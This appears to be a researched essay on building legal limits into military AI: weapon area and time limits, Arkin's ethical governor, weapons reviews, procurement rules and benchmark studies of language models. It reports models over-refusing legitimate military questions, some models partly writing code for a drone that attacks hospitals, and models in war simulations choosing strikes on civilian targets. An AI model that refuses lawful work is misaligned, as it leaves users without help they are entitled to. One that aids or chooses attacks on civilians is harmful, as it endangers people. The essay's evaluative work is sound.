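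A threshold also depends on the classifier's scores meaning the same thing in battle as in testing. According to ARI (Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group), Project Maven's image software was trained mostly on data from Afghanistan. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, American staff tried to use it to follow refugees and found it of little use until they added pictures of Ukraine to its training data. A map boundary does not have this problem and is much easier to test. To be 95% sure that a classifier wrongly flags no more than 0.08% of objects, testers would have to show it about 3,700 objects without a false alarm, then repeat the test for other seasons and landscapes.

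The area limit needs a time limit because the number of objects in the area can change. The count of 50 objects was correct when somebody last looked at the valley. If 100 civilian vehicles an hour then drive in and stay, the expected number of false alarms doubles after 24 minutes. These figures support Directive 3000.09's limits on time and area, although the directive sets no maximum for either.

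### Which rules translate

| Rule | What the machine can measure | How well it translates | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay inside this area | Position | Well | Jamming, or a badly chosen area |
| Stop at this time | A clock | Well | Civilians arrive earlier than expected |
| Never hit these listed sites | Position, against a list | Well, if the list is right | A missing or outdated entry |
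| Attack only armoured vehicles | A classifier's score | Partly | Decoys, look-alikes, unfamiliar surroundings |
| Spare soldiers who surrender or are wounded | Posture and movement, roughly | Poorly | Surrender takes many forms, and some people fake it |
| Do not cause excessive civilian harm | Nothing agreed | Poorly | Any number replaces the judgement the law asks for |

Of these limits, a list of protected sites is the most misleading, because it is easy to build. The target database was outdated, so a ban on striking listed schools would not have protected the one in Minab unless another list had correctly identified the building as a school.

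Limits on target type can be only partly built into military AI, because the law protects people and objects for what they are doing, while a camera mostly records what they look like. Some armies use the same model of armoured vehicle as a troop carrier and as an ambulance, and mud may cover the red cross that distinguishes the ambulance.

Proportionality, which weighs civilian harm against military advantage, is even harder to build in. The advantage of destroying one bridge depends on what the rest of the army plans to do that week, and the weapon does not have that information. There is also no common unit for comparing civilian deaths with a delay to the enemy. Engineers could easily program a cap, such as no attack expected to kill more than five civilians, but that is a different rule, because it would allow five deaths for a trivial target and forbid six even if the attack might end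 the battle.

Limits that are easy to build into military AI can partly substitute for those that aren't. A commander who confines a weapon to open sea or uninhabited desert makes questions of proportionality unlikely to arise. The limits in the Geneva rolling text work similarly. This approach is least useful in cities, where soldiers and civilians are close together.

### Arkin's ethical governor

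Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, tried to program the harder rules directly. His research for the US Army led to the book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), which proposed an "ethical governor", named after the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast.

The governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon itself, and it holds fire by default. It first checks the proposal against prohibitions drawn from the laws of war and blocks the attack if it violates any of them. It then checks whether the rules of engagement call for an attack on this target. If they do, it estimates the harm to civilians from each available weapon and firing position, and looks for an option whose harm is acceptable given the target's military importance. An operator can override the governor but must do so explicitly and take responsibility.

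Arkin's team demonstrated the governor in simulation. One scenario drew on a 2006 incident in which American forces watched a Taliban gathering at an Afghan cemetery and did not attack. The governor also blocked an attack, because the cemetery was a protected site. But the simulation's designers had already supplied the difficult facts, such as where the cemetery was and who was a fighter. With those facts, the rules are fairly simple to program. Arkin hoped that robots would eventually obey the law better than soldiers do, because robots feel no fear or anger. Noel Sharkey objected that no sensor could reliably tell a fighter from a civilian. No armed force appears to have fielded a weapon with such a governor.

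*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014), which cites Arkin's proposal, makes a mathematical objection. It constructs a moral choice whose right answer a computer provably cannot work out, because doing so would require solving the halting problem, which means determining whether a given program will ever finish running. The objection matters less in practice than it seems to, because a weapon that holds fire whenever it cannot decide in time never has to solve the problem. Such a weapon will, however, pass up some lawful attacks.

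### Limits trained into language models

Developers train most of the models that militaries now use for planning and targeting to decline certain requests, rather than having them check a list of prohibitions. This training makes a refusal more likely but does not guarantee it, so testers have to measure how often a model refuses to know how strong the limit is.

In *From Rogue to Safe AI*, Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025) tested whether models refuse openly unlawful requests. They wrote 322 prompts based on the 161 rules that the Red Cross considers binding on every country. One prompt, for example, asked how to disguise fighters as civilians. Three other language models judged by majority vote whether each answer was a refusal. The eight models tested refused between 88.8% (Mistral Large) and 100% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) of the prompts. They were weaker on requests for computer code. When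 a prompt asked for a drone program that would find hospitals and fire at them, models objected, but some still supplied part of the code.

These results are good, but the test used openly unlawful orders, which officers rarely type into a targeting system. The more likely danger is a request that looks lawful but rests on a wrong fact, as at Minab. Training a model to refuse bad intentions would not lead it to refuse such a request, because the request shows no bad intent.

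*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) looked instead at what models choose when nobody asks for anything unlawful. In each simulated crisis, one model played six invented countries for 14 turns. Each country could take three actions a turn from a list of 30, which ranged from diplomatic messages to strikes. Of the 15 kinds of strike, five hit military targets, five hit purely civilian ones such as a hospital or a refugee camp, and five hit "dual-use" ones such as a power station or a bridge, which may or may not be lawful targets. Drinkall ran 30 simulations for each of three models.

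| | Gemini 2.5 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with at least one strike on a civilian target | About one in six | About one in three | Two in three |
| Average strikes on civilian targets per simulation | 0.90 | 1.50 | 3.47 |
| Average strikes on dual-use targets per simulation | 14.8 | 16.8 | 17.4 |

The strikes also became more harmful as the crises went on. Drinkall used past attacks to estimate the deaths from striking each civilian or dual-use target, and the average estimate rose from 16.5 deaths per strike in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

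The study gives better evidence that models differ than that any of them is dangerous. Six countries taking three actions per turn over 14 turns makes 252 actions, so even Llama 3.1 chose a civilian target less than 2% of the time. Drinkall acknowledges that filling half the list of possible actions with strikes may have encouraged violence. Drinkall also acknowledges that the study had no human comparison group, so officers playing the same game might have done better or worse.

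A planner could stop Llama 3.1 from bombing the hospital by deleting that option from its list of actions. The limit would then be part of the software around the model, so the model would not need retraining. In a real headquarters, this limit would be only as reliable as the records of which buildings are hospitals.

Developers have since replaced all the models in both studies. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a later generation in January and February 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Those are out of date too, since the strongest public models are now Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. The rates in these studies therefore can't be used to judge a current system, but a force could rerun the tests on the model it plans to buy.

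Li and colleagues gave nine models 136 situations based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. Three military lawyers turned the law into checklists, including one for proportionality, and three language models used these to grade the answers. Claude Opus 4.6's answers complied with the law in 92.0% of cases, GPT-5.4 Pro's in 88.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in 85.0%. Disproportionate force was the most common violation, making up 38% of the total. The three graders were also among the nine models tested, which is a reason to be cautious about small differences in the scores.

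A buyer writing a specification cannot measure legal compliance by counting refusals. Models that refused more often did not follow the law more closely. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4% of the situations and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 8.1%, yet Claude had the better legal score. The commercial models all refused situations drawn from the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any from the former Soviet Union, although these were just as violent.

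Li and colleagues also tested three models small enough to run on a drone or a field laptop, which kept to the law in only 31% to 38.5% of cases. Engineers often compress such models further by storing their numbers less precisely, which saves memory. At the strongest compression tested, compliance fell to between 7.5% and 14.5%, a proportionally larger drop than in the quality of the models' tactical decisions. A limit that works in the supplier's data centre may largely disappear in the version that reaches the troops, so testers need to examine the compressed version.

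### What a weapons review can settle

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires parties to review new weapons, and this review is the oldest formal chance to set limits before fielding. Reviewers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering by its nature, and whether its user can direct it at a military target. The United States has not joined the protocol but conducts such reviews under its own policy. States don't have to publish the results, and no outside body checks them.

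Laboratory tests can answer these questions once for a rifle bullet, but the answer to the third depends on the surroundings for the munition in the valley. A classifier that wrongly flags 2% of objects in a desert may wrongly flag 10% in a town. A sensible review would therefore approve the weapon with conditions, for example that it be used only in open country, for up to an hour, and against listed types of vehicle. Engineers can build each of these conditions into the weapon.

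A review applies only to the version that the reviewers saw, so it may not cover later updates. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes registering the exact state of each model and tying the review to it. This is the safest arrangement, but it could overwhelm the lawyers if a supplier sends a new version every month. Under a less demanding rule, testers would run a fixed set of trials on every update and send the update back for full review if the results shifted by more than an agreed amount.

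Decision-support software is harder to review, partly because it is disputed whether a program that only recommends counts as a weapon or a method of warfare. Shoker and Dorsey (2026), in *Testing the Limits*, argue that testing the model alone would be inadequate. AI companies' own safety tests leave out the laws of war and military targeting. Shoker and Dorsey think the model needs to be tested together with its data, its screen, the officers who use it, their chain of command and the pace at which they work. They want states to prove before deployment that this whole system can stay within the law.

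Before a system is fielded, testers could plant known errors in a list of proposed targets, have officers review it at the planned speed, and count how many errors they catch. If officers with 20 seconds per target miss half of them and officers with five minutes miss few, the force would have grounds to limit how many targets the screen offers per hour. The Pentagon has published a figure on speed, reporting that new tools, including an addition to Maven, cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97% in an army exercise. Shoker and Dorsey object that saving time is not the same as improving accuracy.

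### Limits in the contract

Directive 3000.09 does not cover most decision-support software, so US purchasing rules are one of the few ways limits on it could become compulsory. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, checked those rules for gaps. They invented a program that recommends targets to a human operator and took it through the planning stage of the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main process for buying software. For comparison, they did the same with an ordinary program that plans fuel-efficient flights.

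The guidance was adequate for the flight planner. For the targeting program, it was explicit about testing, although the parts specific to AI are in supplementary documents that a busy office might miss. On four other subjects it was only partial:

- where training data comes from and how well people have labelled it
- which data, model and settings went into each version, without which investigators may be unable to tell a software fault from sabotage
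- how far performance must fall before someone has to retrain or re-approve the model
- how to confirm, before development starts, that an operator will really be able to override the system.

The Pentagon's rules deal well with testing, the fourth of the six steps, but poorly with the last two, controlling and recording changes. This weakness matters because the supplier changes the software often. The analysis is limited because one of the two authors made all the judgements and the program was hypothetical. Some real purchasing offices probably fill these gaps on their own initiative, but nothing requires others to do so.

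In a 2026 proposal, ARI wants Congress to make companies show, before they win a contract, that their system is robust, that its behaviour can be explained and that people can oversee it. A compulsory "model card" would list the training data and its gaps, the known ways the system fails, and the uses for which it is not certified. ARI's reason for acting this early is that once a system is in service, "doctrine adapts to available capabilities rather than the reverse".

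The list of uncertified uses is the most valuable part because commanders and weapons reviewers can turn it into specific limits. Certification before purchase suits products that already exist, such as a commercial language model. It suits custom-built systems less well, since a company would have to finish and test the system before anyone had agreed to pay for it, and only large firms could afford that. Certifying custom-built systems later, but still before fielding, makes more sense.

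ARI also proposes that people get at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon attacks. Commanders could waive the minimum if they notified Congress, and urgent defensive systems would be exempt. This rule would be easy to program, but five seconds is too short to achieve much. ARI's report says that people keep gaining useful understanding for up to about seven seconds, and that with ten seconds or less the difference between manual and automatic modes becomes meaningless. One officer said that even the 20 seconds per target reported from Gaza often amounted to a rubber stamp. A minimum time also doesn't ensure that anyone looks at the evidence. The planted-error test would be a better basis for setting the minimum.

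### What if the early limit is wrong?

People who set limits before a weapon has seen combat will often guess badly, which is the first half of the Collingridge dilemma. For example, a 40-minute limit may prove far too short if the enemy moves only at night.

The best approach is to design the system from the start to enforce limits on area, time and a list of targets, since that ability is expensive to add later, and to leave the limits themselves adjustable. They could start out strict and be reviewed after, for example, 50 attacks or six months, whichever came first. If nobody held the review, the strict limits would stay.

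The weakness is that wartime pressure nearly always pushes towards looser settings, as when Israel's command reportedly removed its daily limit on civilian deaths. The fifth and sixth steps help with this. A force could let any crew tighten a limit at once, but require someone outside the unit to approve loosening it, based on trial results, and keep a record that investigators can read later. This would stop a tired crew from removing its own limits. A government determined to remove them still could, but its own investigators would be able to see the decision.

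### What do limits cost?

Commanders worry that a limit will let enemies escape who then kill their soldiers, and that can happen. Suppose two of the ten armoured vehicles have left the valley by the time the munition arrives. The area limit then reduces the expected number of targets flagged from 9.5 to 7.6, but avoids 19 false alarms. A commander in a desperate battle might reasonably widen the area if the objects behind those false alarms are mostly wrecks and empty sheds, but this would be very hard to justify if they are buses. A trial can measure how often a limit lets targets escape and how many false alarms it avoids, but someone still has to decide whether to accept that tradeoff.

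For language models, the main drawback of built-in limits is that models refuse legitimate questions, and estimates of how often this happens differ enormously. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) found refusals to be rare. Qwen 3 Next 80B, for example, refused nine questions, or 1.7%. But refusals tended to concern the most serious subjects, such as whom soldiers may attack or how to treat detainees, and left the operator without help. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) used questions written by veterans of the US Army and special forces, and found outright refusal rates as high as 98.2% among 34 models. The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. Models are especially likely to refuse questions that mention violence, terrorism or military technology, even when soldiers have good reason to ask them.

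A precise limit can block less lawful work than a vague one. Mavi and colleagues gave models a short standing instruction that spelled out what the laws of war forbid and require. With it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 94% of harmless questions, up from 66%, and still refused at least 98% of the unlawful ones.

Trials on a test range won't show how an enemy adapts to built-in limits. Once opponents work out that a munition never attacks outside a particular valley or after 40 minutes, they will park outside the valley or wait. A force can keep these settings secret, vary them between missions, and have officers play the enemy in exercises to learn how quickly someone finds the gaps. But the ban on attacking ambulances is public, so some enemies will hide in them, as they already do when humans decide whether to fire.
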